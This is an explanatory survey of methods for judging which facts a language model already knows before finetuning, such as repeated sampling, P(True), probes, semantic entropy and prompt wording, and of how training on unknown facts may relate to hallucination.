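# Deciding which facts a language model already knows before choosing its finetuning targets

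## What does it mean for a model to know a fact before finetuning?

A large language model learns most of its facts during pretraining, when its developers train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Developers then usually finetune it. In supervised finetuning (SFT), they train it further on prompts paired with written responses, called finetuning targets, so that it answers questions and follows instructions instead of merely continuing text. People or other models write these targets, mostly without information about what the pretrained model has already learned. Some targets therefore contain facts that are new to the model, and by 2023 several researchers suspected that training on such targets teaches a model to make things up.

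EntityQuestions, a dataset of factual questions built from the public database Wikidata, includes a question about a bus, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", and records "Volvo Buses" as the correct, or gold, answer. Someone who finds this question in a pool of finetuning data can train the model to give the gold answer, train it to reply "I don't know", or leave the question out. If the model already knows the fact, the gold answer looks harmless, and "I don't know" would teach it to withhold something it could have supplied. If it doesn't, the gold answer trains it to assert something it has no basis for, and the other two options look safer. So the choice depends on whether the model knows who makes the Volvo B58, which is hard to say, partly because "know" can mean several things.

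### How researchers ask a model for a fact

Most of the relevant experiments use closed-book question answering, in which the model answers factual questions from its parameters alone, without documents or search. The facts usually come as triplets of subject, relation and object, such as (Volvo B58, manufacturer, Volvo Buses), which a template turns into questions. Triplets make grading easy and keep facts separate, but ordinary finetuning data is much messier.

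Given a prompt, a model computes a probability for every possible next token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, so the same prompt always yields the same answer. Temperature sampling divides the model's raw scores by a number T, the temperature, converts the results to probabilities, and draws each token at random according to them. T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, a lower T favours the most probable tokens more heavily, and T = 0 is shorthand for greedy decoding.

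A pretrained model that hasn't been finetuned may respond to a question with more questions, because text on the web often does. Researchers avoid this by using few-shot prompts, which place a few solved examples before the question. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) gave a pretrained model the occupations of four other people before asking what kind of work Ron Konopka does. They found that the choice of examples could change the answer even when all the examples concerned the same relation, such as occupation. This is one reason a single reply is weak evidence of whether a model knows a fact.

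Anyone with access to a model's weights can look for knowledge in its hidden states as well as in its replies. Hidden states are the vectors of numbers that the model computes at each layer between the prompt and its output probabilities. The tester records them and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether a proposed answer is correct.

### Producing, recognising and storing

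In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, the Volvo question and scored six candidate answers by several methods. Their automated judge counted two candidates as correct, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo". The question is harder than it looks because B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe score |
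|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

In the everyday sense, to know a fact is to produce it when asked. By that standard, Gemma does not know who makes the bus. Greedy decoding gives "BMW", and none of 1,000 samples drawn at temperature 1 gave the gold answer, "Volvo Buses". About one in a hundred gave "Volvo", possibly only because the word is in the question, so the result of even this simplest test depends on whether "Volvo" counts as correct.

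A weaker requirement is that the model recognise the right answer when someone else supplies it. P(True) measures this by showing the model the question with a proposed answer, asking whether the answer is correct, and taking the probability of the reply "True". For the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", that probability is 0.980, although Gemma almost never generates that answer itself. But the wrong answer "BMW Group" also gets 0.980, and "BMW" scores almost as high. A tester who showed Gemma only the gold answer would have concluded that it knew the fact. A multiple-choice test has the same problem because its result depends on the wrong options. "Volvo Buses" easily beats "Stellantis" but ties with "BMW Group".

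This is why Gekhman and colleagues, in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by comparison. Take every pair made of one correct and one plausible but incorrect answer, and let S be any method of scoring answers with the model. The degree of knowledge K is then

K = (number of pairs in which S scores the correct answer strictly higher) / (number of all pairs).

Two correct and four incorrect candidates make eight pairs, and the last row of the table counts how many each method puts in the right order, with ties counted as failures. K depends on the scoring method, so under this definition we can only say how well Gemma knows the fact according to a particular method. The full definition also averages K over different phrasings of the question, but the experiments used one phrasing per question to save computation.

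The probe, a linear classifier that reads Gemma's hidden states, scores the correct answer above the wrong one in all eight pairs. Its training questions excluded the facts under test, so it could not have learned who makes the Volvo B58 from its own training data. Gemma must therefore contain some information about the right answer that neither its replies nor its verdicts on proposed answers reveal. Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge. The evidence comes only from the ordering of the scores, however. The highest is 0.465, so a yes-or-no test using the probe with a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected all six candidates, including both correct ones.

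Another test for stored facts needs no access to hidden states. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) counts a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in at least one context that resembles its pretraining text. The test either cuts a Wikipedia passage off just before the answer and lets the model continue, or replaces the passage's last sentence with a question. More than half of the gradable replies to either task must be correct. For the Volvo, this would mean giving the model an article about the bus, cut off just before the manufacturer's name, and checking whether it supplies the name.

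Calderon and colleagues use "know" in a much stricter sense than "encode". To know a fact, a model must correctly answer four questions about it, two phrasings in each of two directions, because a model may be able to name the club where Oasis played their first gig and still fail when asked which band played its first gig there. Answering one question correctly, the everyday sense of knowing, falls between the two definitions. The gap between them can be large. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts in the benchmark, yet the frontier models failed to recall 25–33% of facts when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may often elicit facts that seem reachable only with a probe.

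This makes it hard to choose a finetuning target. A wrong answer to the Volvo question is weak evidence that the model has stored nothing about the bus, and a target of "I don't know" might train it to abstain on a fact it would have given if the question were worded differently. But a favourable probe score doesn't guarantee that training on "Volvo Buses" will have the same effect as training on a fact the model can already state. Only training experiments can show which sense of knowing matters for finetuning.

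### Where the conjecture came from

The suspicion that unknown facts teach fabrication grew out of a more general argument about imitation. Behaviour cloning means training a model to maximise the likelihood of what human demonstrators did. Leo Gao (2021), in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, argued that it makes a model overconfident or underconfident whenever the demonstrator knows more or less than the model does. Suppose that the demonstrator knows something that the model has no way to see. The demonstrator does not need to ask about it, and the model, copying the demonstrator, learns not to ask either. To predict what the demonstrator will do, it has to average over everything the missing information might be. With x for the action and h for the hidden information,

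P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h), summed over all possible h.

When the model samples an action from this distribution, it in effect guesses a value of h by drawing from its prior, then acts as though it had observed that value. Gao was most troubled that nothing in the output marks the value as a guess.

A model can also know more than its demonstrator, in which case it will collect information it does not need and then decide as badly as the demonstrator would have. The mismatch can involve skills as well as facts, so a model that is worse than its demonstrator at mental arithmetic will use a calculator too rarely. The problem applies to pretraining as much as to finetuning, and Gao held that GPT-2 and GPT-3 already showed it. The post does not single out finetuning on facts missing from pretraining, although later papers cite it for a conjecture about that case.

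John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the argument specifically about finetuning in a 2023 talk, "RL and Truthfulness – Towards TruthGPT". According to the technology news site The Decoder, Schulman described a pretrained model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, and finetuning as learning a function that operates on the graph and outputs tokens. Suppose a finetuning example pairs a question about the genre of *Star Wars* with the answer "Sci-Fi". If that fact is already in the graph, the model learns to output what it knows. If another example pairs a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo", and that fact is not in the graph, the model learns to answer without knowing. Both answers are true, but on this view the second is a harmful target because this particular model doesn't already know it. Schulman predicted that small models trained on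 ChatGPT's output would learn to hallucinate more often as they learned to follow instructions, because their graphs hold less than ChatGPT's.

*Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Yoav Goldberg, 2023) restates Schulman's argument and makes one of its steps more explicit. When a model does not know the answer in its training target, training can have two results. The model may memorise that one question and answer, which Goldberg considered harmless but not very useful, or it may generalise and learn to make up answers. Since finetuning is meant to make the model generalise, the better it works on such examples, the more it encourages the model to make up answers.

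Goldberg concluded that truthful answering needs reinforcement learning, which scores the answers a model produces, so that made-up answers earn bad scores in the long run. Gao had also noted that reinforcement learning rewards calibration, but warned that a model can learn to exploit a badly designed reward. Goldberg's case against supervised training assumes that nobody knows what the model knows, so nobody can keep the harmful examples out. That assumption weakens to the extent that a trainer can estimate the model's knowledge, find the examples it does not know, and treat them differently.

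Goldberg wrote that the argument "provably holds", but the note contains no formal proof, and readers objected in the comments. One pointed to the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in which models with only supervised finetuning hallucinated less than both the base models and those trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Another replied that the advantage over reinforcement learning was small and held only for the largest model. A third doubted that the argument applies when training updates all of a model's weights, since training might then add the missing fact to the graph. This last objection exposes an assumption in Schulman's Han Solo example, which works only if training changes how the model answers in general, rather than just adding "Solo" to its stored knowledge.

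### Fabrication and factual forgetting

The conjecture is about a model that answers when it should abstain. Several experiments that bear on it measure something else, but both are called "hallucination."

One harm is fabrication, a confident false answer to a question whose answer the model does not know. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) studies this harm. A typical case is a request for the biography of a little-known person, where the researchers want the model to express uncertainty or keep to what it knows. Measuring fabrication requires asking questions that the pretrained model fails and counting how often the finetuned model asserts something false and how often it abstains.

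The other harm is factual forgetting, in which a model answers a question correctly before finetuning and wrongly afterwards. For example, the pretrained model in the 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues reliably named Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind, and it would have forgotten this fact if it named someone else after finetuning. The term comes from *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes factual forgetting from errors that arise because pretraining never supplied the fact. Kaplan and colleagues test Schulman's account against two other possible explanations of forgetting.

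A drop in test accuracy can reveal forgetting, but it misses almost all fabrication. If the pretrained model could not answer a question, and finetuning did not teach it the answer, then "BMW", "Scania" and "I don't know" all score zero. Gekhman and colleagues rely on this in their 2024 study. They keep the facts in the training and test sets separate, so that unknown test questions stay unknown, and attribute differences in accuracy between two finetuned models to questions whose answers the pretrained model knew. This is a sound way to measure forgetting, but it gives only indirect evidence about the original conjecture, which predicts false answers to the unknown questions.

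The amount of forgetting a study finds also depends on which facts it counted as known before finetuning. The 2024 study sorts facts with SliCK, a scheme of four categories based on how often the pretrained model answers correctly, and counts a fact as known if even one sampled answer was right. When asked what kind of work Scott McGrew does, the pretrained model gave greedy answers such as "film director" and "actor", and gave the correct answer, "journalist", only in some sampled answers. If the finetuned model says "actor", the study's definition counts this as a hallucination about pre-existing knowledge, even though the pretrained model's greedy answer was already wrong. Kaplan and colleagues avoid such cases in their main experiments by testing forgetting only on facts that the model got right under every few-shot prompt.

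Neither definition requires the model to have lost the fact. Gekhman and colleagues note that when a finetuned model fails a question it used to answer, it may have lost the fact, or it may still encode something about it and give a false answer anyway. They count both cases as the same kind of error.

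## How does repeated sampling sort facts into known and unknown?

SliCK, the scheme used in the 2024 finetuning study, uses "know" in the everyday sense of giving the correct answer when asked. A single reply is weak evidence of that, so Gekhman and colleagues ask the model each question many times and sort the facts by how often it gives the gold answer.

### From raw counts to a category

For each relation, such as place of birth, the researchers draw ten random sets of four solved examples. Each set makes one prompt, and they put every question about that relation to the model under all ten. Under each prompt the model gives one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at temperature 0.5, with each token drawn from the 40 most probable. An answer is correct if it exactly matches the gold answer. For a question q, gold answer a, model M and temperature T, the sampling estimate is

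P_Correct(q, a; M, T) = (number of answers that match a) / (number of answers generated).

The researchers compute it once for the 10 greedy answers and once for the 160 sampled ones. The two results fix the category:

| Category | Greedy answers correct, of 10 | Sampled answers correct, of 160 |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 10 | any number |
| MaybeKnown | 1 to 9 | any number |
| WeaklyKnown | 0 | at least 1 |
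| Unknown | 0 | 0 |

The first three categories together make up the Known facts.

Take an invented fact. The question is "Who founded Harlow Glassworks?", the gold answer is "Edith Marsh", and the ten prompts give these results:

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer correct? | yes | no | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no | 2 of 10 |
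| Sampled answers correct, of 16 | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 26 of 160 |

P_Correct is 2/10 = 0.2 for greedy decoding and 26/160, or about 0.16, for sampling. The fact is MaybeKnown because some, but not all, of the greedy answers are correct. If the greedy answers under prompts 1 and 5 had been wrong, the 26 correct sampled answers would have made the fact WeaklyKnown. It would be Unknown only if those 26 had been wrong too.

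Gekhman and colleagues sorted EntityQuestions this way for PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They report that 24% of the facts were HighlyKnown, 23% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 36% Unknown, though their counts for the training split work out instead to 24, 25, 17 and 34%. Each fact took 170 model calls, and the whole dataset took more than 15 million.

Many of those model calls are unnecessary if only the category is needed. One correct greedy answer makes a fact at least MaybeKnown, whatever the samples contain, so the 160 samples only separate WeaklyKnown from Unknown. In the training split, the greedy answers alone settled the category of about half of the facts. Sampling only when all ten greedy answers were wrong would have cut the average from 170 calls per fact to about 91.

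### What one correct answer proves

One correct answer is enough to make a fact Known because, Gekhman and colleagues reason, a model that sometimes produces the right answer must have some association with the fact. This reasoning is convincing for the founder of Harlow Glassworks, since a model is unlikely to guess "Edith Marsh" by luck. It is much less convincing when there are few plausible answers.

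Suppose a model knows nothing about a band and picks evenly among 20 musical genres. The probability of at least one hit in 160 independent draws is

1 − (19/20)^160 ≈ 0.9997.

If a model guessed among 20 equally likely answers, it would be right 8 times in 160 on average, and SliCK would count nearly every such fact as Known. If the greedy answer also varied independently from prompt to prompt, ten greedy answers would include a correct one 40% of the time, which is enough to move the fact from WeaklyKnown up to MaybeKnown. With 1,000 equally likely answers, the 160 draws would include a correct answer only 15% of the time.

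The study's counts for single relations suggest that some facts may be classed as Known because the model guesses common answers. For the question "What type of music does [E] play?", only 3% of the facts are HighlyKnown, yet 74% are Known. For places of birth, which have far more possible answers, 5% are HighlyKnown and 47% are Known. The model could also have half-learned many artists' genres, and the counts can't separate the two explanations. A tester could partly separate them by giving the model the same prompts with invented band names and recording how often it answers with each genre.

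Models also favor some answers when they guess, which can make a guess look like knowledge. If a model answers "rock" whenever it doesn't know a band's genre, it will be right about every unfamiliar rock band under all ten prompts, and those facts will be classified as HighlyKnown. The same could happen if it defaults to "United States" when asked which country a work comes from. In that relation, 71% of the facts are HighlyKnown, and nobody has measured how many of those come from default answers.

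### What zero correct answers prove

If all 160 samples are wrong, the model may still have some chance p of answering correctly. The largest p that would produce 160 misses at least 5% of the time solves (1 − p)^160 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.0185. So with 95% confidence, p is below about 1.9%.

Both calculations assume independent draws, but SliCK's draws are correlated because sixteen samples share each prompt. If a prompt's four examples steer the model towards a wrong answer, they affect all sixteen samples. In the invented case, 20 of the 26 hits come from just two prompts. At the extreme, where all samples under a prompt agree, 160 draws carry no more information than ten. The chance that a 20-way guesser scores a hit then falls from 99.97% to 40%, and the upper bound after no hits rises from 1.9% to 26%. Correlation therefore makes a guesser less likely to be labelled Known, but it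 also makes the Unknown label weaker evidence that the model doesn't know the fact.

More samples under one prompt are therefore a poor substitute for more prompts. Gekhman and colleagues checked this by repeating the sorting with fewer than ten prompts. The finetuned model then answered more of the test questions labeled Unknown correctly, so more of those labels had been wrong. With all ten prompts, accuracy on Unknown test questions never exceeded 3.2% after finetuning. But all 170 calls use the same wording of the question, and even more calls with that wording could not show how the model would answer a different one.

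Temperature also matters, because sampling at 0.5 squares the ratio between two tokens' probabilities and so makes unlikely answers much rarer. If a model at temperature 1 gives the right answer 12% of the time and one wrong answer the other 88%, and each answer is a single token, then at temperature 0.5 the right answer's share falls to 0.12² / (0.12² + 0.88²), or about 1.8%. The right answer could then fail to appear in 160 samples, and SliCK would classify the fact as Unknown.

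A model can't have learned invented facts in pretraining, so using them would remove any doubt about whether they are unknown. Gekhman and colleagues considered using them as their unknown examples but decided against it. Facts about invented people represent only a small part of the problem, because new facts are usually about subjects that the model has already seen. If the person is real, a false birthplace may overwrite a true one the model learned, which is a different process from learning something new.

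### Other budgets and other cut-offs

The test that takes the least compute grades a single greedy answer. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun et al., 2025) labels answers this way to build test sets for error detectors, on the grounds that a greedy answer reflects the model's best choice and is easy to reproduce. This suits error detection, which judges one particular answer. It is a fragile test of knowledge, though, because the result can depend on the prompt. The invented fact would pass under only two of its ten prompts.

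Kang and colleagues sample 12 answers to each TriviaQA question and call the question unfamiliar if more than six are wrong. This threshold almost eliminates lucky guesses, but it also labels many partly known facts as unfamiliar. A fact that the model gets right in 40% of samples is Known under SliCK but will usually be unfamiliar here. In Kang's experiments, this label determines whether the finetuning target is the gold answer or "I don't know".

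*When to Trust Context* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps SliCK's category names but replaces its rules with fixed cut-offs. It samples 32 answers per fact at temperature 0.5, using a prompt with four examples. A fact is HighlyKnown if at least 85% of the answers are correct, MaybeKnown from 30% up to 85%, WeaklyKnown above zero but below 30%, and Unknown at zero. The sorting was only a first step in studying when a model should rely on a passage that contradicts its memory. The cut-offs are easy to apply, but they ignore the difference between greedy and sampled answers. If every greedy answer is right but only 70% of the samples are, SliCK labels the fact HighlyKnown and the cut-offs label it MaybeKnown. Chance can also change the label of a fact near a boundary, so one with a true success rate of exactly 85% would reach HighlyKnown in only about 46% of repeated tests.

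Kaplan and colleagues run each question 20 times, each time with three randomly chosen examples. Their main experiments use only the HighlyKnown and Unknown facts, which makes the contrast cleaner but leaves out the facts whose status is hardest to decide. A fact's category also depends partly on the number of prompts, because HighlyKnown is harder to reach with 20 prompts than with ten. If a model has a 95% chance of answering each prompt correctly, independently of the others, it will get all ten right 60% of the time but all 20 right only 36% of the time.

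| Procedure | A fact counts as known if | Chance that a 1-in-20 guesser passes | Result for the invented fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | it is correct | 5% | known under 2 of the 10 prompts |
| 12 samples | at least 6 are correct | about 0.001% | probably known under 2 of the 10 prompts |
| 32 samples with cut-offs | at least 1 is correct | 81% | MaybeKnown, WeaklyKnown or Unknown, depending on the prompt |
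| 20 runs, extremes only | all are correct | close to 0 | almost certainly dropped |
| SliCK | at least 1 of 170 is correct | over 99.9% | MaybeKnown |

The guessing figures assume independent, even guesses, so they show how the rules differ and not how often real models slip through.

Category shares from different studies aren't comparable. Kaplan and colleagues report 46.6% HighlyKnown and 15.8% Unknown, against 24% and 36% in the 2024 study of PaLM 2-S. But they used only four relations, chosen partly because many of the facts were HighlyKnown. On the same four relations, PaLM 2-S had about 62% HighlyKnown and 7% Unknown, so the choice of questions explains more of the gap between the studies than the difference between the models does.

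### Agreement without a gold answer

All of these procedures need a gold answer to compare with. Where there is none, or where nobody trusts it, a tester can still check whether the model's answers agree with each other. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) based *SelfCheckGPT* on the idea that repeated answers about something the model has learned should be similar, while made-up details should vary. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, then 20 more versions of each at temperature 1. Another model checked each sentence of the original against every new version, and the sentence's score was the share of versions that did not support it. Averaged over whole passages, the scores correlated with human ratings of accuracy at 0.78, compared with 0.58 for the best measure based on GPT-3's own token probabilities. Additional samples helped less and less, and four versions were enough for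 a correlation of 0.76.

Short answers allow a simpler measure. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested on question answering, uses ten answers sampled at temperature 1. A language model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. With P(c) as the probability of group c, the semantic entropy is

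SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), summed over all groups.

In the simplest version, P(c) is the share of sampled answers that fall in group c. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, an even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. SliCK's published example of an Unknown fact uses the question "Where is Benedict located?", which PaLM 2-S answered with Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. The entropy of those four answers is 1.39, which is high enough to suggest that the model doesn't know the fact, and calculating it doesn't require the correct answer.

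Such a measure is usually tested by its AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer is rated more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, while an entropy that treats different wordings as different answers averaged 0.69. Researchers still use semantic entropy as a point of comparison. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) adapts it for use across languages by grouping answers with a multilingual embedding model, which turns each sentence into a vector that represents its meaning.

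### When every sample is wrong in the same way

Agreement among samples is evidence that a model knows a fact only if the model rarely repeats the same mistake. That assumption fails on the Volvo question, where most of Gemma's samples would give the same wrong answer, "BMW".

Tan and colleagues call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all mean the same thing and are false. They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. In larger models, inconsistent errors were much rarer, while self-consistent ones were about as common or slightly more so. Anyone who checks only whether the answers agree will therefore mistake a greater share of a larger model's errors for knowledge.

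They also measured how well semantic entropy separates wrong answers from right ones. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for inconsistent errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent errors, which is roughly chance or worse. The second result follows partly from the definition of a self-consistent error. All the samples have the same meaning, so the entropy is zero, while some correct answers come with a little disagreement and so look less certain. The finding about model size isn't affected by this, although the low sampling temperature probably makes agreement more common than at temperature 1.

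Researchers do not fully understand why a model repeatedly gives the same false answer. Tan and colleagues suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training, but did not test either explanation. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not cover consistent errors, and name training on erroneous data as one cause. These errors seem to differ between models. When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time, so a second model may expose many of them.

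Comparing the samples with a gold answer also exposes consistent errors. But SliCK labels a fact Unknown whether the model gives the same wrong answer 170 times or, as with Benedict's location, gives scattered answers. These may be quite different starting points for finetuning, because the target has to displace an answer the model already prefers in the first case, but only adds one in the second. Gekhman and colleagues avoided false facts about real people so as not to mix new knowledge with the correction of old knowledge, yet their Unknown category may contain some of both. Recording the most common wrong answer and its share would take almost no extra work, since the samples already exist.

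### Errors in the grading

Every count so far depends on deciding whether an answer is correct. Exact match rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects some right ones. Gekhman and colleagues read 100 answers it had rejected. Ninety were wrong, six were paraphrases of the gold answer, and four were more or less specific than it. With only 100 answers, the true share of mistaken rejections could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. Gekhman and colleagues had already removed the questions with more than one correct answer, about 4% of the dataset, where exact match could have rejected other right answers.

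Grading errors tend to repeat for the same fact, so an unfair rejection rate of 10% per answer doesn't mean that 10% of the Unknown labels are wrong. If a model always used a founder's maiden name and the dataset recorded her married name, all 170 answers would fail and the fact would be labeled Unknown. The same would happen if a model always answered "Minnesota" for Benedict, because the gold answer is "Hubbard County", which is in Minnesota. For most other facts, an occasional unfair rejection doesn't make the fact Unknown.

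Model judges, which decide whether two answers mean the same thing, accept paraphrases but can misjudge answers that differ in precision. Farquhar and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's groupings agreed well with human raters overall. But in one of their examples, a question about when a television service launched, GPT-3.5 put "1 October 1998" and "1998" in separate groups, which made a consistent model look uncertain.

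A judge can also accept a wrong answer, which matters far more under SliCK's rule than under most others because a single hit moves a fact out of Unknown. If a judge accepts 1% of wrong answers, independently each time, the chance of at least one false hit among 160 wrong samples is 80%, so most facts that should be labeled Unknown would be labeled WeaklyKnown. In practice fewer would be mislabeled, because the same wrong answers recur and the judge will tend to treat them alike. Anyone who replaces exact match with a judge should still require several hits or read the isolated ones.

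Exact match doesn't work on paragraphs, which make up much ordinary finetuning data. For Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses, Kaplan and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B pick out the examples that contain factual knowledge and extract each fact as a triplet. They then turned the triplets into short questions and sorted those with SliCK. This makes repeated sampling usable on realistic data, but the added step can introduce errors. If Llama misses a fact in a response, nobody will test whether the model about to be finetuned knows it.

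## How does the context of a question change what a model recalls?

SliCK can't show how a model would answer a question worded differently. Researchers ran into this problem in 2019, when they usually tested a model's knowledge by asking it to fill in a blank.

### Filling in the blank

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, built LAMA, a set of cloze tests (sentences with a missing word). They counted a model as knowing where Dante was born if it completed "Dante was born in ___" with "Florence". They wrote one template by hand for each relation and found that, for some relations, a different template would have gotten more correct answers from the same model. They therefore described LAMA scores as a lower bound on what a model knows. Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, searched for better templates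 automatically and raised accuracy on LAMA from 31.1% to 39.6%.

Some of that gain comes from better guessing, not from knowledge that the first templates missed. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested templates on BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills in masked words. For the place where a person worked, "x was born in y" scored 40% and "x used to work in y" only 11%. For citizenship, "x returned to y" scored 44% and "x is y citizen" scored zero. The higher-scoring templates express the wrong relation, but they make BERT favour places that are common answers in LAMA. When Cao and colleagues built a second test set in which every answer to a relation came up equally often, the precision of the handwritten templates fell from 30.4% to 16.5%. A higher score is therefore a better lower bound on what a model knows only if the extra correct answers aren't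 guesses.

Putting ten solved examples before each blank raised BERT's precision on LAMA from 30.4% to 36.2%, mostly because BERT gave the right kind of answer more often, such as a city where the relation called for one. Among candidates of the right kind, the correct answer fell in the ranking almost as often (31% of cases) as it rose (33%).

Wording still matters for newer models. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) gave models five wordings of each statement and a fixed list of possible answers. With one wording, the confidence of Qwen3.5 9B differed from its accuracy by about 11 percentage points on average. The gap shrank to about 3 points when they averaged its confidence over all five wordings, using zero for any wording that led to a different answer.

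### Listing pairs instead of asking

A tester can also leave the question out. Khan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, list subjects with their objects and end with the subject under test, as in "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein". The prompt for a subject x is simply

x₁ y₁ x₂ y₂ … xₙ yₙ x,

and the model has to infer from the pairs that the numbers are birth years. Nobody has to choose a wording, so nobody can tune the wording to the test set.

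They compared this with ordinary sentences by asking Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, for the birth year of the physicist Peter Grünberg, which is 1939:

| Examples before Grünberg's name | Sentences with "was born in" | Names and years only |
|---|---|---|
| None (sentences) or one (pairs) | Munich in 1939 | 2007 |
| Real people, correct years | 1939 | 1939 |
| Real people, mostly wrong years | 1939 | 2007 |
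| People unknown to the model | 1939 | 2022 |

The last three rows use two examples for the sentences and four for the pairs. In the sentences, "was born in" already specifies the question, and the examples only show that the answer should be a year, not a city. Wrong years and unknown people show that equally well. In the pairs, only the link between each name and its number conveys the question. One pair is not enough to identify that link, and 2007 is the year Grünberg shared the Nobel Prize in Physics, so the model may have recalled a true fact in answer to the wrong question. In the list with mostly wrong years, only one of the four pairs is correct, so there is almost no link to find. The model also can't infer the link from four pairs about unknown people.

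Including a few examples the model doesn't know in a prompt does little harm to its recall of the others, as long as they are a minority. In a list of 200 Nobel laureates and their birth years, Mistral 7B gave the correct year an average probability of about 0.85 once it had seen enough pairs. Khan and colleagues replaced 40 of the pairs with invented people, and the model's predictions for the rest hardly changed. Giving 40 real laureates false birth years instead made the probabilities for neighbouring pairs drop sharply. A tester can therefore draw examples from a dataset without checking which ones the model knows, but the dataset has to be accurate.

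With 50 examples, the method extracted 61% of facts on average from four open-weight models across 12 relations, against 45% for human-written prompts. Part of the gain came from format, since the gap narrowed to 78% against 71% when the models only had to rank the correct answer above 99 others from the same relation. The human-written prompts also included no examples. For one relation, the original broadcaster of a programme, Khan and colleagues put relation words between the same pairs, and the pairs alone did as well or better. This suggests that the examples produced most of the gain and that leaving out the question did no harm but added little.

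The fifty pairs also show the model which answers are common, so this method needs the same check with invented names as SliCK. It also tests a slightly unusual kind of knowledge, since a model that continues "France Paris; Spain Madrid; Germany" with "Berlin" has matched a pattern but may not connect that pattern with the word "capital", which a user would type.

Chat versions of the models nearly always scored lower on this test than the base versions, so anyone about to finetune a base model should test that model rather than its chat version.

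### Separating storage from recall

All these methods look for a better way to ask a question. Calderon and colleagues instead measure how much the way of asking affects recall. They compare a model's recall of a fact in its original context with its recall when the question stands alone. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

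For this fact, both encoding tasks use the opening of the Wikipedia article, which names the singer, the drummer and the keyboardist but stops before "Bobby Paterson". The four questions that test knowledge don't include the passage. Two ask who the bassist was, one in words close to the article's and the other in more casual language. The other two are reverse questions, which give Paterson's name and ask for the band.

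The model answers each question q eight times at temperature 1. Another model grades the answers, and the score is

g(q) = correct answers / (correct + incorrect answers),

which leaves out partly correct and ungradable replies. Encoding requires g(q) > 0.5 on *at least one* of the two passage tasks, and knowing requires it on *every one* of the four questions. The reasoning is that reproducing a fact once is enough to show that the model stored it, whereas knowledge shouldn't depend on how someone asks.

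Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models and put the four questions to each with and without thinking, meaning text that the model generates before its answer. They always test encoding without thinking, so that a model can't work out the answer from other facts. The results sort each fact into one of five profiles, shown here with the percentage of facts in each for four of the models:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
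|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | without thinking | 10.4 | 36.2 | 61.6 | 72.2 |
| Recall with thinking | yes | only with thinking | 3.6 | 8.6 | 21.5 | 14.9 |
| Recall failure | yes | no | 28.9 | 31.6 | 12.2 | 10.9 |
| Encoding failure | no | no | 56.7 | 23.1 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Inference without encoding | no | only with thinking | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The strongest models encode 95–98% of the facts, and most of their failures are failures of recall. Increasing model size mostly helps with encoding. Between the 1B and 27B versions of Gemma 3, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% of facts, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%.

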